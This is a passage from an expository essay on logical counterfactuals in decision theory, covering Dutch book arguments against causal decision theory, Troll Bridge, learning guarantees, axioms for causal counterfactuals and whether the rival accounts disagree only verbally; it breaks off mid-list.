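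The argument also doesn't show which expectation should change, since Demski concludes only that the expectations should agree. In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz mentions philosophers who think a deliberating agent should treat its acts as evidentially independent of the past. On that view, the conditional expectations above would be 5 and 6, and the bookmaker would have nothing to exploit.

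### What the bookmaker has to assume

The first assumption is that the agent is unsure what it will do. A causal agent that knows its own rule can work out that it will take both boxes. Both methods then give that action an expected value of 1 dollar, and a contract about taking one box is worth nothing. The two methods can still disagree about the action the agent is sure not to take, which is the case a theory of logical counterfactuals most needs to cover. Demski accepts this limit but thinks realistic agents rarely know exactly what they will do.

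Exploration would make every action possible, but a reader of the revised argument showed that this may not be enough. Another reader illustrates the problem with someone who would press a harmful button only during a seizure and has bought insurance that pays out if she does. After deciding not to press it, she sells the insurance cheaply, expecting it to pay nothing. This is a mistake because she might still have a seizure. But under a causal model that distinguishes her decision from what her body does, she should keep the insurance. Similarly, an exploring agent that sells the contract as part of its deliberate choice still holds it when exploration overrides that choice, so its loss is not certain. Demski replies that CDT should also make good recommendations to agents that might not follow them, and that here it recommends accepting a sure loss.

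Demski's argument also requires that the agent learn nothing relevant between the two offers. Suppose the agent becomes sure, after buying the contract, that it will take both boxes. It now expects them to contain 1 dollar, so it values the contract at 5 dollars and won't sell it for 1. Demski thinks this requirement is reasonable, because considering an action is not the same as learning that one will take it.

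An agent that foresaw the second offer could also protect itself by refusing to pay 2 dollars for a contract it expected to sell for 1. But it would then turn down a contract it would gladly buy if it could commit to keeping it. Demski considers this conflict between earlier and later preferences a fault in the theory. A causal decision theorist may be less troubled, having already accepted that, before the predictor makes its prediction, it would be worth committing to take one box.

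Finally, the bets must not change the decision. An early version of the argument used an agent that would take a certain path only if cosmic rays had damaged it. The bookmaker offered 0.5 for taking that path, in exchange for 12 if cosmic rays had hit the agent. A critic noticed that this bet could make the path the best choice, so the agent would take it deliberately and taking it would no longer be evidence of damage. Demski proposes making the stakes tiny, for example by multiplying every payment by 0.001. This fails if two actions are exactly tied, and he concedes that it is not fully convincing. In the Newcomb example, the contract does not change the choice, because the agent still calculates that taking both boxes is 1 dollar better, whether it keeps the contract or sells it.

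Bets can also interfere with each other. Schwarz imagines an agent who has bet heavily that she will not buy any more bets that day, and who might therefore refuse every offer. He also asks why the mere possibility of a sure loss should matter. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a theory of learning called infra-Bayesianism, raises a similar objection to logical inductors. She finds it unclear why an agent should guard against trades that nobody in its environment can make. Demski accepts this as a weakness, but values Dutch books because they lead to principles that seem attractive for other reasons.

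### Whether a sure loss is a mistake

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) make a similar objection in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. They describe a single choice in which an agent following CDT loses money on average, and extend it to a Dutch book that takes place over time.

Some causal decision theorists accept such losses. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* describes a game in which an agent and its clone each decide whether to open a box. If a coin lands heads, a player who opens a box gains 60 dollars. If it lands tails, each open box costs both players 40. Opening a box therefore gains a player 10 dollars on average, whatever the other does, and two causal agents both open theirs. Each has also paid 65 dollars for a bet that pays 140 on tails, which looks like a good bet. These are the results for each agent:

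| Coin | Both open their boxes | Neither opens a box |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 60 − 65 = −5 | −65 |
| Tails | −80 + 75 = −5 | 75 |

The causal agents always lose 5 dollars, while evidential agents leave their boxes closed and gain 5 on average. The post nevertheless argues that CDT is right. If the clone is going to open its box anyway, an agent that kept its own closed would end up with −65 or 35, an average loss of 15, which is worse than a sure loss of 5. Calling the loss a mistake assumes that the clone's choice would have changed too, which is what the two theories disagree about.

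Such comparisons do not always favour EDT. In *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) describes a series of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT, and argues that for almost any two theories, there are cases that favour each.

### Two theories and a compromise

If we accept the Dutch book argument, it seems simplest to define counterfactual expectations as conditional ones. But Troll Bridge counts against this definition, because a proof that crossing leads to an explosion lowers the conditional expectation for crossing, so the agent doesn't cross. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski tries to resolve the conflict by combining two opposing theories.

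The subjective theory, which Eisenstat favoured for some time, does not look for one correct set of counterfactuals. Demski compares it to probability theory, whose axioms constrain beliefs without determining which are correct. A version he calls permissive CDT has a primitive conditional C(A|B), meaning that A would be true if B were. Its main axiom is that C(A|B) and B imply A. This makes some counterfactuals testable. For example, an agent that believes it would get nothing by taking the 10 can test that belief by taking it. Any further axioms must be weak enough to allow taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The agent takes whichever action looks best, without a chicken rule or forced exploration.

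Permissive CDT can cross the bridge because a proof that crossing leads to −10 does not have to change what the agent thinks would happen if it crossed. But its counterfactual expectations may differ from its conditional ones, so the Dutch book applies.

On the inferential theory, an agent should reason about an action as it would about new information. A Bayesian updates on the action, and a proof-based agent adds it as an axiom. The two kinds of expectation are then the same, so the bookmaker has no difference to exploit. But from "crossing leads to −10" and "I cross", the agent must infer that it gets −10, so the Troll Bridge argument succeeds.

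Demski's compromise requires the two expectations to agree in fact but lets them differ within a hypothesis. Suppose the agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations are both 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. The argument for an explosion then fails:

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to −10. The conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10, but the counterfactual expectation can remain 10.
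2. The agent therefore crosses because it expects a good result. This is not one of the troll's dumb reasons, so the agent gets 10.
3. The provability of "crossing leads to −10" therefore doesn't make it true, so the agent can't use Löb's theorem to prove it.
4. Without that proof, the conditional expectation stays at 10, and the two expectations never actually differ.

A troll could instead punish any agent whose two expectations differ, but Demski thinks this would be as unfair as punishing agents that cross despite a proof that crossing is bad.

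A reader proposed a more troublesome troll for an agent that works out its counterfactuals in some other logic. This troll would blow up the bridge if that logic is inconsistent, so the original argument might work within it. Demski replies that the other logic could be too weak to support the argument. But he admits that his agent might still learn reasoning that makes it refuse to cross, depending on how much money each trader in its market starts with. His proposal makes crossing permissible but doesn't identify what is irrational about refusing.

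The example also does not explain why the expectations should agree. Demski hopes that learning will make them agree. If they differ and the agent considers the action safe, it has a reason to try the action and find out which is right.

### Repeated Newcomb

To test this idea, Demski supposes that an agent faces the small Newcomb problem again and again. Let p be the probability that it takes one box. Two hypotheses compete in its market:

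- On the *physical* hypothesis, taking one box would yield 10p dollars and taking both would yield 1 + 10p.
- On the *logical* hypothesis, taking one box would yield 10 dollars and taking both would yield 1.

When the agent is almost sure what it will do, the hypotheses nearly agree about the result of that action and differ only about the other action. When p is 0.5, they also disagree about what will actually happen. The physical hypothesis gives 5 and 6, and the logical hypothesis correctly gives 10 and 1, so one would expect the logical hypothesis to win.

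Whether a trader profits depends on how the market settles bets about the untaken action. Suppose prices are based on the physical hypothesis. A trader who believes the logical one buys a share in the payoff of taking one box for 5 dollars and sells a share in the payoff of taking both for 6. The agent then takes one box and gets 10, so the first share rises to 10 and the trader gains 5. But the agent's payoff shows that the large box was full, and by the physical hypothesis, taking both would have yielded 11. If bets about the untaken action stand, the second share rises to 11 and the trader loses 5 on it.

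| What the agent does | One-box share | Two-box share | Total if bets stand | Total with refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box, gets 10 | +5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Takes both, gets 1 | −5 | +5 | 0 | +5 |

With standing bets, the trader breaks even despite being right about every actual payoff. Betting more on one share than the other doesn't help on average if p is accurate, because the extra gains in some rounds cancel the extra losses in others. The physical hypothesis can therefore survive forever. Demski regarded this as a failure to learn and left open whether some cleverer strategy could profit. A reader suggested that the price for the untaken action might not move, so the trader would gain 5 each round. Demski answered that it would move as long as the physical hypothesis dominated the market.

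With refunded bets, the trader gains 5 dollars in either case, and the physical hypothesis loses money. But this works only while the agent is unsure what it will do. If p falls to 0.001, the trader gains just 1 cent each time the agent takes both boxes. Refunds can also protect a false belief about an action the agent never takes, as in Garrabrant's construction for the 5-and-10 problem.

It isn't obvious that the physical hypothesis should lose. Eisenstat once defended it as reasonable for an agent that thinks the predictor rewards taking one box only when the agent does so as an experiment. Such an agent would explain each payment of 10 dollars as a reward for experimenting, so no number of payments would change its mind. Demski replies that a learning rule that lets the agent keep this suspicion also stops it from learning in the ordinary Newcomb problem.

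Refunds also cause a problem in Troll Bridge. If traders build refunded contracts from ordinary shares, a proof that crossing leads to −10 makes any share in "the agent crosses and gets 10" worthless. Demski therefore wants a contract that can't be split into such shares and that a trader can settle only by seeing whether the agent crosses and what it gets. Its price could differ from the usual ratio of probabilities even when that ratio is well defined. He admits that this "sounds like a huge hack" and expects the agent would still need the chicken rule.

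### What a learning theorem would need

A learning guarantee states conditions under which an agent eventually does well. Demski thinks a good one could rule out many decision-theoretic paradoxes at once. One reader objected that any method is optimal by the standard of its own prior. Demski agrees that guarantees of that kind are weak but points to a stronger kind from infra-Bayesianism. Infra-Bayesian agents use hypotheses that describe only part of the world. If the world fits one of these hypotheses, the agent should eventually earn at least as much as that hypothesis implies it can.

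A theorem for Demski's agents would need an assumption that rules out traps, which are actions with irreversible bad consequences. An agent should not press a button that might destroy the world just to check its expectations. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) shows that traps are a problem even for an agent that acts optimally on its beliefs and gives the true environment a positive probability. One of its examples is an opponent that cooperates until the agent defects and then defects forever. An agent that fears it faces such an opponent may reasonably never try defecting, even if its fear is wrong, because a single defection would permanently end cooperation.

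Demski would let agents experiment only when the information seems worth what they give up to get it. He hopes to prove that a patient agent then explores enough unless it believes there are traps. Kosoy considers it fairly clear that excluding traps is enough for infra-Bayesian learning. For example, if there are finitely many hypotheses and each episode starts afresh, the agent can treat the hypotheses as options and use a standard algorithm to learn which one to follow.

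The agent also needs adequate feedback about its utility, but ordinary experience gives it feedback only on the action it takes. Eisenstat has a theorem about whether agents that can rewrite themselves would keep their decision theory, and it assumes feedback on untaken actions as well. Demski suggests that a human supervisor could provide some of this feedback. But a supervisor who says what an untaken action would have yielded is already using some notion of a counterfactual, so the agent would learn the supervisor's notion.

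Permissive CDT probably requires a third assumption, that there are no Newcomb-like problems. When payoffs depend on which action the agent was going to take, experiments can't reveal what the other action would have yielded in the same round. Demski defines Newcomb-like problems as those in which CDT and EDT differ, so a theorem that excludes them can't decide between the two theories. He hopes his compromise can learn without this assumption, which would be an advantage over permissive CDT.

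The other assumptions also exclude disputed cases. In Troll Bridge, the agent never learns what happens when it crosses because it never crosses, but an agent that knows there are no traps can safely try. The theorem also doesn't cover single decisions, because its guarantee concerns the long run. Together, the three assumptions leave mostly repeated, safe problems such as the 5-and-10 problem, where everyone already agrees which action is best.

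Oesterheld and colleagues prove a guarantee that covers Newcomb's problem. If in every round the agent can efficiently identify an option that pays at least some known amount whenever the agent takes it, then the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of those amounts. Taking one box is such an option, since it always yields 10 dollars here. The guarantee also protects the agent from repeated schemes to extract money whenever it could instead leave with a sure payoff. The agent doesn't need to avoid traps because it aims only at the reward in the current round and ignores any lasting damage.

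These agents avoid long-run betting losses and learn from experience without assigning any reward to untaken options, so an agent can pass both tests without any notion of logical counterfactuals. A theorem could still show that one way of using counterfactuals learns faster or in more environments than another. But if two notions led to the same actions and rewards, no such result could distinguish them.

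### What has happened to the conjectures

By 2021 Eisenstat had accepted the Dutch book argument and given up permissive CDT for something closer to EDT. Demski wrote then that the problem of counterfactuals seemed "mostly settled" if some remaining mathematics worked out. Readers later asked whether anyone had attempted that mathematics, and nobody in the discussion reported success. One reader described a theory under which an agent would avoid the Dutch book and cross the bridge, but had not fully formalised it and had no learning theorem for it.

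The main conjectures therefore remain open. *When is CDT Dutch bookable* asks which assumptions would turn Demski's sketch into a general theorem, and the revised argument answers this only in part. Nobody appears to have proved that the compromise's two expectations converge, or settled whether the physical hypothesis can survive standing bets in a full logical inductor. Demski also suspected that permissive agents would be more likely than his own agents to rewrite themselves when they expected Newcomb-like problems, but he did not prove it.

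Research on learning has made more progress by changing the question. One example is the 2023 theorem by Oesterheld and colleagues, though they only conjecture that their agents could be built using a logical inductor with pseudorandom exploration. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements infra-Bayesian agents for simple Newcomb-like problems. Bell and colleagues showed that agents that learn the value of each action may never reach the best policy in such problems, and the paper cites this as a reason to evaluate whole policies instead.

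## Whether axioms could single out one notion

Tests based on bets and learning can't separate two notions of "would have" that lead to the same actions and rewards. A characterisation theorem might, because it shows that exactly one object satisfies a list of conditions. For example, the only increasing function f on the real numbers with f(1) = 3 and f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y is f(x) = 3x. Anyone who accepts the conditions has to accept the function. For logical counterfactuals, the conditions would be axioms that any acceptable notion of "would have" should satisfy.

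### Axioms for causal counterfactuals

Axioms of this kind exist for ordinary causal counterfactuals. *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals* (Galles and Pearl 1998) studies structural-equation models, in which each variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables. To find what would happen if X had the value x, one replaces the equation for X with X = x and solves the new system. Suppose a switch is off, current flows if the switch is on, and a lamp lights if current flows. If current flowed, the lamp would light but the switch would stay off, because the switch's equation has not changed.

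They discuss three axioms:

- Effectiveness: if X were x, then X would be x.
- Composition: if setting X to x would make W equal w and Y equal y, then setting X to x and W to w would also make Y equal y. Supposing something that would have happened anyway changes nothing.
- Reversibility: suppose that, with X set to x, setting W to w would make Y equal y, and setting Y to y would make W equal w. Then setting X to x is enough to make Y equal y.

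*Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* (Halpern, 2000) adds equality (Y can't have two different values under one supposition) and definiteness (Y must have some value). It also describes a model that shows what reversibility excludes, in which X and Y copy each other and each can be 0 or 1. Setting either variable to 1 would make the other 1, but if neither is set, both may be 0.

Halpern proves that these five axioms, together with propositional logic, are sound and complete for models whose equations always have exactly one solution. This means one can derive from them exactly the statements true in every such model.

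The axioms still do not single out one set of counterfactuals. Two models of the 5-and-10 problem can satisfy every axiom and disagree about what taking the 5 would yield. In both, the agent takes the 10 and gets 10, but taking the 5 would yield 5 in one model and nothing in the other. The axioms determine which inferences are valid, but the equations have to come from somewhere else. For a lamp, they come from experiments or knowledge of circuits, but there is no agreed source of equations for what a program would have returned.

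Quite different accounts can satisfy the same axioms. Galles and Pearl found that effectiveness and composition also hold in David Lewis's closest-worlds semantics, though reversibility does not. They conclude that in models without feedback, the causal interpretation imposes no restrictions beyond Lewis's. The causal and Lewisian logics differ more in models with feedback. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025) cites work by Zhang on the subclass of causal models in which Lewis's principles are valid.

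### A check on logical counterfactuals

At a MIRI workshop on decision theory in May 2015, one participant proposed using Galles and Pearl's axioms as a sanity check on logical counterfactuals, and later worked out whether provable implication satisfies them. The axioms translate only loosely to arithmetic, because standard structural-equation models have finitely many variables, each with finitely many possible values (*Reasoning About Causal Models With Infinitely Many Variables*, 2021), while arithmetic has infinitely many sentences and no obvious division into variables. The participant therefore let x, y and w be any sentences of PA, and read "if x were true, y would be" as □(x → y).

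Effectiveness becomes □(x → x), which always holds. Composition holds too, because if PA proves x → w, then x ∧ w has the same provable consequences as x.

Reversibility can fail. It requires PA to prove x → y whenever it proves both (x ∧ w) → y and (x ∧ y) → w. But these two premises imply only that y and w are equivalent given x, and y and w could both be false. The participant found that the axiom holds if PA also proves x → (y ∨ w), but given the two premises, this extra condition is equivalent to the conclusion, x → y.

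This failure does not depend on using proofs. A defender of UDT wants to say that if A() returned 5, its twin program B() would too, and that if B() returned 5, A() would too. Reversibility then implies that B() actually returns 5. The same argument with 10 implies that B() actually returns 10. It can't return both, so any notion on which twins vary together in both directions violates reversibility.

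One can keep the axiom by treating both programs as a single variable. But then someone has to decide in advance which programs share a variable, and provable implication was attractive because such connections could be proved instead of specified by hand.

Equality and definiteness correspond to two failures that Fallenstein identified. Equality fails if PA refutes x, and definiteness fails if the counterfactuals are ambiguous. Fallenstein's third-person definition restores equality by giving no answer when PA refutes x, but it loses effectiveness, because a refuted x no longer leads even to x. Definiteness is also too strong for some ordinary causal models, such as those in *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (Barbero 2026), whose laws don't fix a unique effect.

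To include logical inductors, we can count y as what would happen if x were true when the limiting prices make y certain given x. The results are then as follows:

| Axiom | Provable implication | Chicken rule, for the agent's own actions | Inductor conditional, with limiting prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | holds | holds | holds |
| Composition | holds | holds | holds |
| Reversibility | can fail | can fail | can fail |
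| Equality | fails if PA refutes x | holds | fails if PA refutes x |
| Definiteness | can fail | can fail | can fail |

Effectiveness and composition are the only axioms that hold in every column. The material conditional also satisfies both, so the axioms that the rival accounts share do not exclude even the silly conditionals that any account was supposed to avoid.

Composition is also open to dispute for programs. Ibeling and Icard (2018), in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, evaluate "if X were x" by running a program while holding X at x and ignoring instructions to change it. In their example, Bea and Cam would each help Alf if he were in trouble, unless the other were already helping. If Alf were in trouble, each would look, see nobody there and set off, so both would help. But if Alf were in trouble and Bea were helping, Cam would see her and stay at home.

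Ibeling and Icard acknowledge that specifying when Bea is helping would remove this conflict, but they think always requiring such detail is excessive. They also prove that composition can fail arbitrarily badly. A program can test whether a variable is being held fixed by copying it, trying to flip the original, and checking whether it changed. A program that tests all its variables this way can respond to each combination of fixed values however its author chose, so what happens with X fixed implies nothing about what happens with X and W fixed. For deterministic programs that always halt, effectiveness, equality and definiteness still hold, but composition does not.

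This shows that someone who starts from programs rather than equations could reasonably reject composition. It doesn't refute composition for the three accounts, because a logical counterfactual need not be an intervention on a running program.

### The action actually taken

Another widely supported principle is that if X is in fact x and Y is in fact y, then Y would be y if X were x. Statisticians call this the consistency rule. Pearl, in *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference*, argues that it is a theorem of the logic of counterfactuals rather than an extra assumption. It follows from composition when one starts with no supposition.

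Each of the three accounts gives the true outcome for the action the agent takes, though under different conditions:

- Suppose A() really returns a. If PA proves "A() = a → U() = u", then u is the true utility, because PA is sound. If A() and U() are ordinary programs that halt, PA always proves such an implication, since it can trace both runs. If they use a halting oracle, it may not.
- The same holds for an agent with the chicken rule, provided it finds a utility for every action and so does not give up before comparing them.
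- A logical inductor can be wrong on any particular day. But if the agent takes the same action every day and some fast method predicts the payoff, the conditional expectation for that action approaches the true payoff. If the payoffs look random to every fast method, the expectation is right only on average.

For an action the agent doesn't take, there is no true outcome with which to compare the answer. The agent's choice provides a little information about its own ratings, since it would not have taken the 10 if it had rated the 5 higher. But it reveals only that the agent rated the 5 no better. Here are two assignments of utilities that an agent might use:

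| | Utility of taking the 10 | Utility of taking the 5 | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment P | 10 | 5 | takes the 10 | 10 |
| Assignment Q | 10 | 0 | takes the 10 | 10 |

Both are right about the 10 but disagree about the 5. An observer can't tell from the choice and the payoff which one the agent used or which one is correct. Any rating of the 5 below 10 would have led to the same choice and payoff.

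An experimenter could learn more by offering a bonus for taking the 5. An agent that uses P switches to the 5 when the bonus exceeds 5 dollars, while an agent that uses Q switches only when the bonus exceeds 10. At a bonus of 11 dollars, the agent that uses Q expects 11 dollars in total but gets 16, which looks like good evidence that its assignment was wrong.

However, the universe with a bonus is a different program, and A() returns something different in it. Any conclusion about the original problem depends on assuming that the bonus changed nothing else, which is reasonable for the 5-and-10 problem but not for Newcomb's. In the small version with prizes of 1 and 10 dollars, a causal agent takes both boxes and gets 1 dollar. Offered 2 dollars to take only the large box, it does so, finds 10 dollars there and leaves with 12. A defender of UDT and a causal decision theorist would both predict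 this result correctly, but they will interpret it differently. The defender of UDT will say that taking one box would have yielded 10 dollars even without the bonus. The causal decision theorist will say that the predictor foresaw the effect of the bonus, and that the large box is empty without it.

### Squeezing an informal notion

A theorem can sometimes fix an informal notion without an agreed list of axioms. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) traces the best-known example to a 1967 paper by the logician Georg Kreisel. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, sets out the general method, which is to find a precise condition that is clearly sufficient for the informal notion and another that is clearly necessary. If one can prove that everything satisfying the necessary condition also satisfies the sufficient one, the informal notion coincides with both conditions.

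Kreisel's own case was logical validity. Smith presents it for arguments in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some":

1. If a standard proof system derives the conclusion from the premises, the argument is valid, because each rule preserves truth.
2. If the argument is valid, no reinterpretation of its terms as being about natural numbers makes the premises true and the conclusion false. Such a reinterpretation would be a counterexample.
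3. If there is no such reinterpretation, the proof system derives the conclusion. This follows from the usual proof of Gödel's completeness theorem.

So an argument is valid exactly when the system derives its conclusion, and nobody needed an exact definition of validity to show it.

Smith warns against reading too much into this, because people's untutored ideas about validity don't settle whether everything follows from a contradiction, or whether "the cup contains water" entails "the cup contains H₂O". The squeezing argument works only after one has chosen a sharper notion, validity in virtue of form, and one could have sharpened the original ideas differently. Andrade-Lotero and Dutilh Novaes raise the related difficulty that several formal systems may be available, so one needs criteria for choosing among them.

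The Church–Turing thesis is a useful comparison because it also equates an informal notion with a formal one. According to the thesis, the functions that a step-by-step algorithm can compute are exactly those that a Turing machine can compute. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again*, mentions as support that searches for counterexamples have failed and that different attractive ways of making "algorithm" precise have all picked out the same functions. Neither is a proof, but Smith defends the minority view that a squeezing argument can supply one. Smith stresses that the thesis concerns which functions the notion covers, not what the word means, so definitions with quite different meanings can all be correct.

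Logical counterfactuals lack the first kind of support, since researchers have found counterexamples to each precise proposal that attracted much interest. Provable implication and the inductor conditional do converge to some extent. If PA does not refute "A() = a" and proves that "A() = a" implies utility u, then the limiting prices make u certain given a.

This agreement is weak evidence, because the two accounts rely on the same step. *Logical Induction* proves that conditioning an inductor for PA on a sentence gives an inductor for PA with that sentence as a new axiom. Both accounts therefore add the action to the axioms and look at what follows. If PA refutes the action, the enlarged theory is inconsistent. Once the deductive process outputs a contradiction, there is no consistent assignment of truth values under which a trader could make further gains. Every market with computable prices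 then meets the logical induction criterion, so the theorem does not constrain the conditional prices.

### Possible bounds for "would have"

To squeeze logical counterfactuals, we need a condition that is clearly sufficient for "if A() returned a, U() would return u" and another that is clearly necessary. Kreisel's example suggests these:

- Sufficient: PA proves "A() = a → U() = u".
- Necessary: PA does not prove "A() = a → U() ≠ u", so the outcome is at least consistent with the action.

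The two conditions conflict if PA refutes A() = a, because every utility then meets the sufficient condition and none meets the necessary one. We can avoid this by considering only actions a for which PA does not refute A() = a. The conditions then coincide whenever PA proves which utility the action yields. If PA does not settle the utility, they differ, because no utility meets the sufficient condition and at least two meet the necessary one.

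*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* raises the more serious problem. In its universe, action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent, yet PA proves that action 1 yields 0. PA does not refute action 1, so both conditions apply, and 0 is the only utility that meets either of them. The mathematical part of the squeeze therefore succeeds. But if action 1 would really have yielded 10, the squeeze gives the wrong utility, because provable implication is not sufficient and consistency with PA is not necessary.

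Someone could reject the intuition and insist that action 1 would have yielded 0. That would save provable implication as a definition but not as a lower bound. A squeezing argument needs bounds that everyone accepts before the theorem is proved, and many people who understand this example don't accept this bound.

Much weaker bounds are close to undisputed:

- Sufficient: A() returns a, and U() returns u.
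- Necessary: it is not the case that A() returns a and U() returns something other than u.

For the action the agent takes, the true utility meets both conditions and no other utility meets either, so the squeeze works. For any other action, no utility meets the sufficient condition and every utility meets the necessary one. The squeeze so determines only the case that was never in doubt, where A() returns its actual value.

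A bound between these extremes would have to exclude proofs that reason backwards from the action. One candidate counts u as the result of a if PA proves that *every* program that returned a in the agent's place would get u. Such a proof can't use the agent's own code. If the consistency of PA is added as an axiom, this bound gives 10 as the result of action 1 in Eisenstat's universe. But it makes replacement counterfactuals sufficient for logical ones, which defenders of UDT deny in cases such as modal UDT's evil problem.

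### What a characterisation would settle

A characterisation theorem is in fact easy to prove for the provably extensional problems of Fallenstein's optimality theorem, where every program that takes action i gets f(i). Suppose that a notion of "would have" assigns an outcome to each action of each agent, and that it meets two conditions:

- Truth: for the action an agent takes, the notion assigns the outcome the agent gets.
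- Independence: in a given problem, the notion assigns the same outcome to action i for every agent.

Only one notion satisfies both truth and independence. A program that always takes action i gets f(i), so truth requires the notion to assign f(i) to that program's action. Independence then requires it to assign f(i) to action i for every other agent. This notion also satisfies truth for all agents, because the problem is extensional.

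The theorem is correct and selects a single notion, but it would persuade only people who already favour replacement counterfactuals. Independence amounts to the claim that we can find out what an agent would have got by looking at a different program. Provable implication violates this in the evil problem, where action 2 leads to the second-best outcome for modal UDT but the best outcome for a program that always takes action 2. Someone who thinks the universe's copy of modal UDT should change with the agent will consider this result correct and reject Independence.

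Other axioms would favour other notions. Requiring equivalent programs to return the same value under every supposition excludes the causal treatment of twins, and requiring the past to stay fixed excludes UDT's treatment of Newcomb's problem. In each case, defenders of the excluded treatment have a reason to reject the axiom. Nearly everyone can accept effectiveness and truth about the action taken, but these axioms do not determine what would follow from the actions not taken.

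Axioms replace a dispute over definitions with a dispute over conditions. This is progress only if people disagree less about the conditions. They may, because someone can be unsure about a complicated definition but quite sure about a simple principle that implies it. Axioms can also show people what their view requires them to give up, as the argument about twins does for anyone who wants both UDT and reversibility. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski looks for constraints on coherent counterfactuals, but aims more modestly to rule out some sets of them. Nobody has yet proposed conditions that the defenders of all three accounts accept and that also determine what A() would have got by returning 5.

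## Whether the parties mean the same thing

People may disagree about axioms for "would have" because they mean different things by the phrase. This happened in game theory, where two researchers proved theorems that were both correct but seemed to contradict each other.

### Two theorems about a turn that never comes

Players have common knowledge of rationality when all of them are rational, all know this, all know that they know it, and so on. At a conference round table in 1998, Robert Aumann stated a theorem that such players will follow backward induction, the method of solving a game from its last move to its first. Robert Stalnaker stated a theorem that they need not. Halpern, in *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, explains how both theorems could be correct even though they seemed to use the same definitions.

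The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* presents a game Halpern devised for this purpose. Ann and Bob take turns and always get the same payoff:

1. Ann can stop, which gives each of them 2, or continue.
2. If she continues, Bob can stop, which gives each of them 1, or continue.
3. If he continues, Ann can stop, which gives each of them 0, or continue, which gives each of them 3.

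On the last turn, Ann should continue. Bob can foresee this, so he should continue too, and so should Ann on the first turn. Backward induction therefore gives each player 3.

Now suppose that Ann plans to stop at once, but to continue if she ever reaches the last turn. Bob plans to stop if he gets a turn. Both plans are common knowledge. Ann's first move is rational, since continuing would get her 1 instead of 2. Whether Bob is rational depends on a turn he won't get. Aumann and Stalnaker both require that, for every turn a player could have, the player would choose rationally if the game reached it. They interpret this condition differently:

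- Aumann judges Bob's plan by what Bob actually knows. Bob knows that Ann would continue on the last turn, so he knows that continuing would get him 3 and stopping only 1. His plan is irrational. The example is therefore not a case of common knowledge of rationality, and Aumann's theorem survives.
- Stalnaker judges the plan by what Bob would believe if he got a turn. Bob was sure that Ann would stop, so he would be surprised, and he might no longer be sure what she would do next. Continuing might then get him 0, and it isn't irrational to prefer a certain 1. Both players are rational in this sense, this is common knowledge, and they get 2 instead of 3.

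In Halpern's model, a function takes a situation and a turn and returns the nearest situation in which the game reaches that turn. The function keeps everyone's plans for the rest of the game the same, so Ann would still continue on the last turn, but Bob's beliefs about her plan can change. Halpern recovers Aumann's result by preventing this change, with the condition that when the game reaches an unexpected turn, players must still rule out any later moves they had ruled out before.

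This removes the contradiction but does not settle how Bob should respond to a surprising move. Defenders of backward induction can argue that players should keep expecting rational play whatever has happened so far. The encyclopedia notes that this becomes less plausible if an opponent deviates often or systematically. People can debate this question of belief revision without using the disputed conditional.

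Bob's situation resembles that of an agent that can prove what it will return. According to *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022), Stalnaker pointed out that Aumann's notion of rationality involves reasoning about turns a player knows will never come. Bonanno (2013), in *An epistemic characterization of generalized backward induction*, avoids this difficulty by using models without counterfactuals.

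### Doing without the disputed words

David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some expression means. He takes an example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and people argue about whether he goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of it, to its right, behind it and to its left. Once people distinguish the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

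Chalmers's test is to ban the disputed expression and see whether the parties can still state something they disagree about. They can also introduce a new word for each proposed definition.

We can try this on Eisenstat's universe, where action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise, and action 2 pays 5. The agent takes action 2. One person says that action 1 would have yielded 0, and another says 10. Without "would have", "counterfactual" or "leads to", they can agree on all of the following:

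- PA is consistent, and the agent gets 5.
- PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 0".
- A program that always takes action 1 gets 10.

Let "would₁" stand for provable implication and "would₂" for what a different program would get in the agent's place. Both parties accept that action 1 would₁ yield 0 and would₂ yield 10. If they then have nothing left to disagree about, their dispute was verbal.

But the parties may also disagree about whether the agent made a mistake, or whether anyone should build agents that reason this way. Chalmers stresses that a dispute over the same sentence can be verbal between one pair of people and substantive between another.

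In Newcomb's problem, a clear disagreement remains under the ban. A defender of CDT and a defender of UDT can agree about how the predictor works and that the contents of the boxes are already fixed. They can also agree that people who take one box usually leave richer, and that it would pay to commit to taking one box before the prediction. When they face the boxes, the CDT defender still takes both and the UDT defender takes only one. Both want as much money as possible, so different goals don't explain the disagreement.

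The parties may mean different things by "should". Chalmers recommends repeating the test on any doubtful word that remains, but he warns that a language may not have enough words to restate the dispute. If "good" were a language's only moral term, banning it could leave people unable to state their moral disagreements, but this wouldn't show that those disagreements were verbal. "What should I do?" may be equally hard to restate without "should". Someone facing the boxes who asks for advice needs to know how many to take, and distinguishing two senses of "should" doesn't answer that.

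### Three jobs for a conditional

Philosophers often use two sentences about the Kennedy assassination to illustrate the difference between kinds of conditional. Anyone who accepts that someone killed Kennedy can reasonably say "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did". Only a person who believes in a backup assassin, or something similar, will say "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have".

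In the 5-and-10 problem, people might want a conditional about taking the 5 for three purposes:

- **Guiding a choice.** The program has to compare the 5 with the 10 before it returns anything.
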